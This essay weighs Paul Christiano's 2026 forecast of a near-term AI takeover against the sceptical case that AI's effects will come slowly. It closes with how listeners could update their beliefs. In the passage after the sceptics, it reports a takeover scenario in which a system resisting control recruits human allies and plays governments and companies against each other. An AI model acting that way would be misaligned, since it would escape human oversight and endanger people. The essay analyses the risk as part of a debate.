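Christiano's latest warning has a much nearer date. At Hinton's annual lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can, and that he hoped governments would slow them down. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would run things as humans do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thought many people would probably die. In 2023 he had put the chance of a takeover at 22%.

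A week later, Christiano gave estimates for the coming year: a takeover risk nearer 10% than 1%, and perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence if nobody slowed down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires superintelligence first, the two figures imply at least a 30% chance that people would lose control of it, since 10% is 30% of a third. A listener can therefore doubt his conclusion by doubting that superintelligence will arrive so soon, that people would lose control of it, or both.

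Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the strongest case against him in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they accept much of what he says about AI's progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics for assuming that a superintelligence would remove such obstacles. Because they expect capable models to be widely available, they would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, rather than rely on making every model safe.

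They also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, which many forecasters expect to lead to superintelligence. Most tests of this ability use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

Part of Christiano's evidence is open to this objection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Proofs are among the easiest things to check. But he also cited METR's finding that research at Anthropic seemed to be moving about twice as fast as before, which is harder for the sceptics to explain. Patel asked him why AI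 companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Kapoor and colleagues' view would predict slower revenue growth, although a company can speed up its own research long before its customers change how they work.

The sceptical case is weakest on AI research itself, because an AI company can put a better model to work on its own research the same day, whereas a new drug has to go through hospitals and regulators. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to compete with or control, and he doubts that institutions would hold it back. According to Gibbs, a system resisting control could recruit human allies and play governments and companies off against each other, and the public would not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies.

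Christiano expects superintelligence soon, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought in June 2026 that it could arrive within two to three years. According to Reed, who wrote up the interview, Irving thinks companies' plans for controlling it might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will. That claim is more modest than putting the odds at 50%, and easier to defend. Christiano's percentages are personal judgements, and he admits that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them from theft.

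Both sides have interests at stake, though Christiano's warning seems to go against his. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when, speaking as a private citizen, he asked OpenAI to halt work it depends on. Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new institute to study the obstacles they believe will slow AI's effects.

Christiano's forecast can be checked much sooner than one for 2100. Suppose a listener thinks that Christiano, who puts the three-year risk of takeover at about 50%, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% are equally likely to be right. If companies carry on at full speed and there is no takeover by November 2029, the listener should reduce their confidence in Christiano from 50% to about 33%. If governments slow development down, as he wants, his forecast will go untested, much as Amodei's warning did once companies added safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues plan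 to repeat their tests of open-ended research as models improve. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, sceptics will lose one of their best reasons for doubting that AI can soon improve itself.
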